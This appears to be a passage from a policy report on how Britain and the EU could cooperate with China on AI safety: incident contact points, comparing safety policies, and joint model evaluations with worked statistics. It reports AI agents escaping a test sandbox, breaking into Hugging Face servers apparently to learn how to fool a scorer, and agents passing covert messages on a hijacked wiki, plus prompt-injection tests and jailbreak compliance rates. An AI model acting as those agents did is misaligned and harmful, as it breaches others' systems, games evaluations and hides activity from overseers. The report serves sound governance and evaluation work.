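**Political content.** China tests for political content more rigorously than for any other risk on this list, and this is the only one that the UK and the EU cannot treat as a shared problem. A model that accurately describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could fail a Chinese assessment. The UK and the EU have no reason to count that answer as a safety failure, and their researchers would more likely consider a refusal to answer a defect. AISI and the EU do study political influence, but they examine whether a model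 can manipulate people on a large scale, whatever opinion it promotes.

### Shared words, different duties

The overlap is therefore smaller than it may appear. A Chinese provider's safety assessment mainly concerns prohibited content, while in the EU the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess whether the model could escape control or help someone make a weapon. "Independent checks" can also cover different risks. Li Yangchun, of a Chinese state research institute, described to 央广网 a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, any of which could cover compliance with censorship rules or risks involving pathogens.

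TC260's Framework 3.0 also counts export restrictions by "individual countries", such as American-style technology controls, among the safety risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews reports that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to choose sides. A British or European negotiator who accepted the framework as the basis for a joint list of risks would also be accepting a Chinese complaint about Western trade policy.

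Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, is more optimistic. He told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". That seems true of experts, probably including European ones. But governments show their priorities in what they make compulsory, and Beijing's requirements still give content risks much higher priority than pathogen risks.

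### Can a narrow set of risks be separated out?

The best reply to these objections is that negotiators do not have to agree on the whole of AI safety. China's rules already make it possible to discuss frontier risks separately from content, since its content requirements are in the Interim Measures and the 2025 standards, while most of its material on frontier risks is in the framework and the agent policy. Experts could compare tests for dangerous biological knowledge without the UK or EU recognising any Chinese content assessment, and whether a laboratory protocol works does not depend on a country's political system.

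Yao Xu and colleagues make a similar case from the Chinese side. They advise governments to settle for a "greatest common denominator" instead of a complete set of global rules. They think countries can begin cooperating on evaluation methods, risk frameworks and incident reporting, which have little political sensitivity. They also want firm red lines against systemic loss of control and AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, but would leave countries free to differ on matters such as privacy and jobs.

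This works best for biological and chemical weapons, which none of the three governments wants private groups to be able to make, and for models that deceive evaluators, which would make everyone's tests unreliable. It works for loss of control if negotiators name specific behaviours, such as a model disabling a shutdown script or copying itself to another computer. Cyberattacks are harder to isolate because states use the same skills against each other, but criminal groups and runaway agents could still be a shared concern.

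Even a short list of shared risks would need careful wording. Yao Xu and colleagues name disinformation, cyberattacks and misuse of models among the cross-border risks on which countries should cooperate first. A British or EU official might take "disinformation" to mean foreign interference in elections, but the Cyberspace Administration of China could also apply the term to accurate reporting that the Party wants to suppress.

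## What could the official dialogues put on their agenda?

The two best items for the official talks are a contact point for AI incidents and a comparison of developers' safety policies. Both would help each side without teaching anyone how to build or misuse a powerful model. Researchers have published longer lists, but mostly for the United States and China, so their ideas need some adjustment for Britain and the EU.

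### What researchers have proposed

The one proposal written for Britain dates from David Lammy's trip to Beijing in October 2024. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, took three ideas from the statement that the IDAIS scientists had signed in Venice the month before:

- Emergency preparedness: governments agree on how to call their AI safety authorities together, and on a minimum set of measures that each keeps ready.
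- Safety assurance: developers stop work on models that reach certain levels of risk.
- Verification research: governments fund independent work on how outsiders can check a developer's own safety tests.

Singer thought these ideas were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal Western ones. China's rules on political content were not up for discussion, and Singer wanted British officials to vet any technical exchange in case it helped China build better models. Emergency preparedness is the closest of the three to something diplomats could agree on now. Stopping work on a dangerous model would need legal powers the British government doesn't have.

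Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), a team linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took a more systematic approach in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance. Two team members then rated the countries' agreement on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material matched, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged.

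Agreement was strong on reliability and on telling users how a system works, but only moderate on dangerous capabilities and model evaluations. The two sides differed partly in how they framed the problem. CAICT's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

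According to its Oxford summary, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state groups. Talks on technical standards would be limited to the safety of commercial products, and industry bodies would work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a computing threshold. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues left out topics they considered too sensitive.

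The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American evidence comes from an executive order by President Biden that his successor has rescinded. That matters less for the UK and EU talks, which would have to replace the American documents with the AI Act and AISI's work anyway. The Chinese documents still apply, although TC260 has written much more about frontier risks since then. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss.

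Two Chinese proposals followed in September 2026. Liu Chong suggested a shared vocabulary of AI risks, with each level of risk tied to a level of response. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua think tank CISS, proposed that the American and Chinese governments start with misuse by non-state groups and name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao also admitted that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda, so Britain and the EU may have some room to suggest one.

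### Four tests for an agenda item

Four questions help to sort these ideas: whether both sides would gain, whether the work would pass on dangerous or strategic knowledge, whether each side has a body that could carry it out, and whether outsiders could tell that it had been done.

| Item | Do both gain? | Risk of passing on knowledge | Bodies able to do it | Can outsiders check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
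| Shared vocabulary | Yes | Very low | TC260, AISI, AI Office | Yes, if published |
| Incident contact point | Yes | Depends on the detail in each notice | Foreign ministries and cyber agencies | Partly |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Yes, a great deal | High once talks turn technical | Many agencies, and the developers | Mainly for open-weight models |
| Comparing safety policies | Yes | Low, if limited to published texts | AISI, AI Office, CnAISDA and its members | Yes |
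| Help for developing countries | Mostly diplomatic gains | Low | Foreign and development ministries | Yes |

**A shared vocabulary** would deal with the trouble over *anquan* described earlier. Chinese and American experts in the CISS–Brookings dialogue noticed early on that they lacked common definitions, according to a Brookings transcript (2025). Europeans have a starting point in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The Commission tries to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework, according to the law firm Freshfields. But China is not an OECD member and may not want to adopt the OECD's terms unchanged.

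Linking the vocabulary to levels of response, as Liu does, would make it more useful but harder to agree on. For example, level one could be an agent that tries to escape a test environment, which the developer would only have to log. Level two could be an agent that succeeds, which the developer would report to its own government. Level three could be an agent that enters someone else's systems, which that government would report to the other. Officials could define all three levels quickly, but they would argue for much longer about whether a government should be obliged to report level three incidents. It would make sense to publish the definitions first and leave the responses voluntary for a year or two.

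**An incident contact point** is a pair of named offices that answer at any hour, like the channel Washington has proposed to Beijing. Xiao gives the best argument for one. A government that finds an AI agent in its power grid may have little time to tell an accident from an attack, and if it distrusts the other side, it will tend to assume an attack. Outsiders couldn't listen to the calls, but the two sides could publish the names of the offices, the dates of their drills and the number of notices each year.

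**Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups** offers the largest gain, since no government wants a terrorist group to have a capable biology model. Discussing it also carries the greatest risk of revealing sensitive information. Talks about what a biology model must not explain would give hints, as would sharing test questions. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both American and Chinese sources worry about theft of model weights, but a foreign government that learns how a developer protects its weights could use that knowledge to steal them.

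Theft is also irrelevant for a model whose developer publishes the weights. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, at how close Chinese open-weight models had come to the American frontier. For such models, officials could more usefully discuss what developers check before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They could do this without going into technical detail, and anyone could test the published model to see whether the checks worked.

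**Comparing developers' safety policies** can begin with documents already public. Under the EU Code, signatories are expected to publish summaries of their safety frameworks where this helps to assess or reduce risk, and Zhipu AI promised in Seoul to publish how it would keep risks below a limit. Officials could compare what level of risk would make each company stop, who decides, and when outsiders get to test. Siddiqui and colleagues rated agreement on risk assessment and on disclosure as weak, so the policies would probably differ a good deal on these points, which is a reason to compare them. The comparison would show what companies promise, but much less about what they do.

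**Help for developing countries** is the only one of the five that already appears in an official text, the readout that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in May 2025. According to the Chinese ambassador, Britain took part in a Chinese-hosted meeting on the subject earlier that month (China Daily, 2025). China and Zambia also co-chair a group of countries at the United Nations that promotes such help, according to CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*.

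It easily passes three of the tests, which is probably why it got into the readout. But a course on using AI in farming doesn't address frontier risks, and Beijing gains more from it diplomatically than London does. It would be more useful if the two sides jointly trained officials from smaller countries to test open-weight models or respond to an AI-enabled attack. Those countries will use the same models and have few people who can examine them.

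### A worked example: the agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found an unknown flaw in a tool that fetched software packages and used it to get out, according to OpenAI (2026). They then broke into the Hugging Face platform through a malicious dataset and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

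Nobody knew at first whose agents they were. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

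Suppose the same thing had happened at a laboratory in London, and the agents had entered a platform in Shanghai. The hypothetical notice below shows what the British government could have told Beijing on 21 July, what it could have added by the end of August, and what it should have withheld.

| | First notice, 21 July | Later update | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | AI agents under test at a named company; no government directed them | About 700 agents took part | Design and full abilities of the unreleased model |
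| Dates | Break-in around 11–13 July; company found evidence on 20 July | Main attack began on 8 July | Nothing |
| Way in | Flaw in another firm's software, which has been told; malicious dataset | Name of the software | Working attack code |
| Harm | Servers entered; some internal data and credentials accessed | 41 servers; four private code repositories | The credentials and data themselves |
| Cause | Provisional: agents wanted the answers to a test | Agents wanted to learn how the test was scored | Full records of the agents' reasoning |
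| Response | Stricter controls on testing; investigation under way | Unreleased model deactivated; accounts on four other services affected | Names of the account holders |

The row on causes shows why a first notice should be provisional. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records and concluded, as Forlini describes, that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A government that had presented the first explanation as settled would have had to correct itself five weeks later.

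Governments could follow OpenAI's example in handling the software flaw. OpenAI told the vendor and mentioned the flaw on 21 July, but didn't name the product, Artifactory, until a week later. Governments that don't trust each other should be at least as careful when they exchange notices, because either side's hackers could use an unpatched flaw.

Beijing would care most about the words "no government directed them", which it couldn't confirm directly. But if the notice gave times and network addresses, Chinese investigators could check those against the platform's own logs. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack, so there would be plenty to compare. A match would show that the British account of the break-in was accurate, but not why the break-in happened. A state could also pass off deliberate spying as an escaped agent, so the two sides should agree that a notice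 doesn't settle who is to blame.

In the British case, the company would inform AISI, which would check the technical facts. The Foreign Office would then send the notice to China's Foreign Ministry, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre would send the addresses and other traces to China's national cyber emergency team. The Chinese side would alert the platform and the Cyberspace Administration. Using two routes would let diplomats explain what the event means politically while engineers shut the intruder out.

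The contact point should also take questions about possible incidents, because the victim may notice one first. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it had caused it. In the hypothetical Shanghai case, Chinese officials could have asked on 16 July whether any British laboratory was running a test that matched the intrusion, which might have led the company to check its logs some days sooner.

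Xiao sees the incident as a sign of how much international cooperation matters, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), on their own machines. The incident is better evidence for the usefulness of open-weight models, since Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without any help from Beijing.

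### How the notice fits with reporting laws

A notice between governments would supplement the reports that companies must already send their regulators, and could borrow from them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a first report to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response. After learning of the model's involvement, the provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same provision would be worth including in any agreement with China.

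The five-day rule would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report, but it is doubtful that the rule applied. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting regime. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report covers only providers of models already on the market. The argument is strong for the internal prototype that led the attack, but weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released and had already distinguished from the "pre-release" model in its July statement. Whether OpenAI filed a report on the incident is unconfirmed.

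OpenAI did file an EU incident report on another case. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. An agreement with China would face the same problem with the least serious incidents. The two sides could report escapes that cause no damage in a yearly summary and reserve urgent notices for agents that enter someone else's systems.

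China's rules, by contrast, cover cybersecurity incidents that harm networks or data, whatever the cause, according to DLA Piper (2025). The Cyberspace Administration's reporting measures, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who operates a network in China, including foreign companies. The duty to report begins at a set level of severity, for instance when an incident involves the personal information of more than a million citizens, as Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives a deadline of one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical, while DLA Piper also mentions a four-hour limit for certain cases.

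In the example, the platform in Shanghai might have to report within hours, but the Chinese measures would not require it to know that an AI agent was responsible. The AI Act requires the developer to report, but the developer may know about the agent and not the damage. Separate EU cybersecurity law also requires some victims to report. A Chinese developer whose agents broke into a company in Paris might have nothing to report under the Chinese measures if the break-in harmed no network in China. A bilateral notice would be most useful in that case, because it would connect the side that knows the cause with the side that can see the harm.

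Britain has no law that makes AI developers report such events. In her September letter to the AI minister, which the House of Commons published, Chi Onwurah also asked what reporting requirements exist and whether they are adequate. It is unconfirmed whether the minister has replied. Until Parliament passes such a law, a British notice to Beijing would depend on a company choosing to tell AISI.

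### A British agenda and a European one

Britain's main asset is people who know how to test models. OpenAI cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol when it explained the July incident, and few governments have staff whose work a leading developer would cite in this way. A British agenda could start with the contact point, then move to how investigators reconstruct what an agent did and how to build test environments that agents can't leave. The last topic suits both sides, since neither wants its own laboratories to cause the next incident. An exchange of test methods could follow. Britain can't promise that its developers will take part.

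The Commission can offer rules, and it should first propose comparing safety policies. Chinese companies that sell models in Europe need to know what the AI Office expects in a safety framework or an incident report. The Commission published a form for such reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, and Chinese regulators could go through it line by line with their European counterparts. The two sides could also discuss the computing threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only five to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. China will face the same question if it ever registers models by computing power, as Chinese legal scholars have proposed.

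The AI Office's enforcement powers also make the conversation more awkward. A Chinese official can describe a developer's weak spots to researchers at AISI, but telling the AI Office the same thing could start an investigation. The Act also limits what the office may pass on from company reports, so the Commission would need a developer's consent or a clear legal basis before it sent Beijing much of the notice above. The office is also short of staff. The unit that handles these powers had 36 people when they took effect in August, according to The Next Web. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 and cited AISI's recruitment as a model.

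## How could China and a European partner test AI models together?

The easiest joint test for China and a European partner would use a model that anyone can download, a set of harmless tasks, and a method agreed in advance. Each institute would run the test on its own computers, so neither would have to give the other access to its laboratories or share secrets. Ten governments and EU bodies have already worked out much of the method without China. American and British government institutes have also tested Chinese models without Chinese help.

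### The steps of a safety evaluation

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a task from an international test of AI agents. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as reading a file for its user, but someone has hidden an instruction in the file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger.

Evaluators first choose a risk and define exactly what to measure, which here is whether the agent obeys instructions from outsiders. A partner who sees this choice learns what the other side worries about. That hardly matters in a test of hidden instructions, but a test of attacks on a power grid could reveal which parts of the grid a government thinks are weak.

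Next, the partners write the tasks. Seah and colleagues adapted most of theirs from public collections and built simulated tools, so no real money could move. The main risk in sharing such tasks is that developers will train on them. Questions about biological weapons could also help an attacker directly. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 article by Canada's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to withhold such questions but describe how they built and checked the set, perhaps adding invented examples.

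The third step is elicitation, which means finding the tools, prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one. To keep the test fair, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests splitting the tasks. Evaluators explore with a handful, use roughly 70–80% to tune their prompts, and save the remaining 20–30% for the final result. A rival would probably learn most from this step, because a technique that raises a test score can also make a product or a cyberattack work better.

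Then a person or another AI model scores the results. In the example, the agent passes if it ignores the hidden instruction. It fails if it sends the money or refuses the harmless job. A partner could safely see this marking scheme. But the marking scheme for a test about a laboratory protocol has to describe a correct answer, which makes it as sensitive as the questions.

Finally, the evaluators interpret the scores. They must check whether the model cheated, such as by finding the answers online, and whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. They also work out how far chance could have moved the score. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, and the 95% range is 74% to 89%. An overall score is of little use to an attacker, but the full records might show which prompts get past a model's safeguards.

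### How risky is it to share evaluations with a rival?

The most systematic answer comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. The 22 researchers compared four areas of technical work:

- verification, meaning ways to check a claim such as how much computing power a training run used
- protocols, meaning shared good practice such as safety frameworks and incident standards
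- infrastructure, meaning software and computers for safety research
- evaluations

They then asked whether cooperation in each area would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
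| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but that this is no reason to avoid the harder two. Evaluations got their "moderate" rating because tests in biology or hacking can involve specialist knowledge that a government wants to protect. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content doesn't have this problem. Writing a set of questions together carries little risk, but a joint test may give the partner access to the model and to the systems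 that run the test.

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and didn't try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, so a safe area could also be a fairly useless one. The paper also puts all evaluations in a single row, although their risks vary widely. By its reasoning, the hidden-instruction test would be close to minimal in every column, while a pathogen test might deserve worse than "moderate". Negotiators would do better to rate each test separately.

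Later work mostly supports the caution about content. ISED would keep weapons questions and methods for defeating safeguards out of public reports, but would share some with trusted governments. Its examples of trusted recipients are members of the international network, which China hasn't joined. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that even with the network, the two institutes should share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

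The worry about sharing elicitation methods looks weaker than it did in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues gave the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and was later used in products. The network has since published general advice on elicitation, including how to vary prompts and how much reasoning to allow, so a Chinese institute would learn little from hearing it in a meeting. The worry still applies to methods tuned to a particular dangerous task, and neither side should expect to get them.

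### The international network's joint tests

That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it and made the UK its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China was still not a member in July 2026, and there is no record of a Chinese institute taking part in any of the network's three joint tests.

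| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Subject | Trying out joint testing on three sets of questions | Safeguards in different languages; hacking | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Open and closed models, names withheld |
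| Languages | 14 in one set | 10 | 9, including Mandarin |

The first test was mainly a trial of the testing process. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says its members ran the model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together. They learned that small changes in method can greatly affect the results, which is a strong reason to agree on a method before comparing scores.

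For the second, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked its scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people and the model disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

The third test was the largest. In the part on leaks and fraud, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. The better agent acted safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. In one category of the earlier test, which used conversations instead of agents, the safe share had reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison only suggests that a model that gives safe answers may still take unsafe actions.

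Scoring was also harder. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers, one on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. For example, some agents started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers counted that as a failure, but some AI judges did not.

In the hacking part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of puzzles. The choice of puzzles affected success far more than anything else they varied. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its prompt made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt only one of the models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's online summary lists it as Model F. Someone evidently swapped the labels. This slip is trivial between allies,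 but in a test with China it could start an argument about whose model was unsafe, so the partners should check each other's summaries before publishing.

Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is no record that Canada ran one either, so money alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

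If a Chinese institute only translated tasks and marked answers in Mandarin in a joint test, Beijing would have to take the results on trust, as would London or Brussels if the roles were reversed. To avoid this, both sides would need to run the models themselves, as AISI and the AI Office did in the hacking part. Bucknall and colleagues consider what a partner might learn or damage, but not who controls the test.

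A Chinese partner could also help with language. In the third test, both AI judges were stricter than human reviewers in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. Chinese researchers might be able to find out why. The benefit is modest, since Australia had already run Mandarin tests in the second exercise.

Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The members have moved on to writing guidance, and after meeting in Seoul in July 2026 they planned to focus on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide and the test reports are public, so a British or EU team could use them with a Chinese partner without first settling whether China should join.

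### Testing Chinese models without China

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without its developer's approval. In 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that when testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions like those in the earlier example.

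These findings are serious, and Chinese researchers could check them on the same models. But CAISI combined them with claims about cost, popularity and Communist Party narratives, and its report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI's mandate, described on its page at NIST, the US standards agency, also includes representing American interests abroad. A Chinese official who wanted to dismiss the results could easily find a reason. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in.

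British researchers have also worked with a Chinese model, GLM-5. An AISI team used it to study whether a model behaves better when it realises it is being tested, according to an AI-generated summary of the team's post (Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*). The researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Alterations based on something irrelevant, such as where a book was placed, changed the blackmail rate just as much. This result casts doubt on a method that Western developers use. The team could run the experiment because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

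Cooperation would help most by giving a partner time to test a model before its developer releases the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of cybersecurity risks and planned to release them roughly two weeks after launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. During those weeks, outsiders could use the model through Z.ai's online service, but they couldn't retrain it or strip out its safeguards, as an attacker could after the release. A partner with early access to the weights could have tried this while Z.ai could still reconsider the release.

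Developers also know things that the weights don't reveal. If outside researchers noticed a model reasoning about how its answers during training would shape later versions, the developer would be better placed to find out whether that reasoning had affected the training. The developer would also know whether the training data included the questions from a particular test.

Agreeing on test settings would also help. Z.ai says on its public page for *GLM-5.3* that it replaced some of the checks for cheating in standard tests because the originals had rejected valid answers. The new checks may well be better, but they make the scores harder to compare with other people's. Finally, a Chinese developer or regulator would probably find it easier to act on a weakness that a Chinese institute had confirmed.

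### Four forms of cooperation

**Sharing methods only** requires the least trust. Chinese and European evaluators could compare the network's guide with a Chinese equivalent line by line, then agree on a template for reporting the exact model version, prompts, settings, number of attempts, scoring rules, results and margin of error. TC260's working group on AI safety would be a natural place for this work, since its chair has proposed exploring mutual recognition of test results. However, neither side would see whether the other actually follows these methods.

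The institutes could run **parallel tests of open-weight models**. Each would download the same two models, one Chinese and one Western, and test them at home with public tasks. Including a model from each side would keep the exercise from looking like an inspection of China. Chinese institutes can test Mistral's open models as freely as European institutes can test Z.ai's. The teams should first confirm that they have identical files and run them in the same way. NAAIMES warns that a compressed or badly configured copy can behave differently. That difference could easily look like a disagreement about safety.

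**A common set of harmless tasks** requires more trust, because each side hands over material that the other's developers haven't seen. Each institute might write 100 tasks and keep them private until the day of the test. The tasks could include hidden instructions, simulated fraud, or a fake computer on which an agent must let a shutdown script run. These tasks can measure a few of the behaviours that make people fear losing control of AI. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a virus, and neither government should claim otherwise.

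**Testing in a secured environment** could in principle handle more sensitive material. One institute would supply the questions and the other would supply the model. A sealed part of the processor would run the test and release only the agreed results, so neither side would see what the other had put in. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials suggesting that such a system can keep test questions private. Both sides would have to trust the chip, the software and whoever ran the site, and a poorly designed report could still leak information. They might use a site in a third country such as Singapore, but this would make sense only after several years of working together. Legal and security rules would also limit what each side could share.

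The second and third forms together would make a good first project. They need no unreleased model or dangerous questions, and others could try to reproduce the result.

### What if the two institutes get different results?

Suppose a British and a Chinese institute each give the same model 200 tasks with hidden instructions. The model fails 60 (30%) in Britain and 76 (38%) in China. A newspaper might report that the Chinese test was harder, or that one side had made a mistake.

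The first thing to check is chance. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points. The gap of 8 points lies inside it, so the institutes couldn't rule out that they had measured the same thing and got slightly different luck. With about 270 tasks each, the same gap would have fallen just outside the margin.

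But the samples aren't independent if both institutes used the same 200 tasks. A task that tricks the model in London will often trick it in Shanghai too. Pairing the results task by task takes this into account, because tasks with the same outcome at both institutes tell us nothing about the gap. What matters is how many tasks came out differently, and in which direction. Here are two ways to arrive at the same 30% and 38%:

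| | Results mostly agree | Results often differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed at both | 56 | 28 |
| Failed only in Britain | 4 | 32 |
| Failed only in China | 20 | 48 |
| Passed at both | 120 | 92 |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| 95% margin | 4.7 points | 8.7 points |

The margin is 1.96 × √(D − 16²/200) / 200, where D is the number of tasks with different outcomes in the two tests and 16 is the difference between the two failure counts. In the left-hand column, D is 24 and the gap is well outside the margin, so something about the two tests must differ. In the right-hand column, D is 80 and the gap is within the margin, so chance could explain it.

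Single runs may well produce the right-hand pattern. In the network's third exercise, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks in one set of hacking puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. The institutes should therefore run each task several times and compare the averages. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task would be a reasonable start.

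Agreeing on prompts would remove one possible cause of a real gap between the two teams' results. If the tools and settings also match, scoring is the most likely cause, and the institutes can check this by exchanging records of what the model did. Suppose the British team found 30% failures in its own test and the Chinese team found 38% in its own. If the Chinese team also finds 38% when it scores the British records, the teams are marking the same behaviour differently. If it finds 30%, they agree on the marking, and the difference arose when they ran the model.

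But identical prompts may not suit the model or the purpose of the test. NAAIMES recommends that scoring always be the same, but that evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of may need to adapt their prompts. The two institutes could therefore test in two rounds. In the first, they would use identical prompts to check that they can reproduce each other's results. In the second, each would try its own best prompts, and the final score would come from tasks that neither had used for tuning. If one team then found a clearly higher failure rate, both should take the higher figure seriously, since an attacker could also choose the prompts that work.

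## What stands in the way of sustained technical cooperation?

Spying disputes do the most damage to cooperation today. Britain's dependence on American AI models would be harder to remove, because better relations with Beijing would not change it. Export controls and secrecy laws mainly affect the dangerous kinds of test. Two more ordinary problems are that the people who attend the talks seldom test models themselves, and that nobody has published a plan for what should happen next.

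### Spying and cyberattacks

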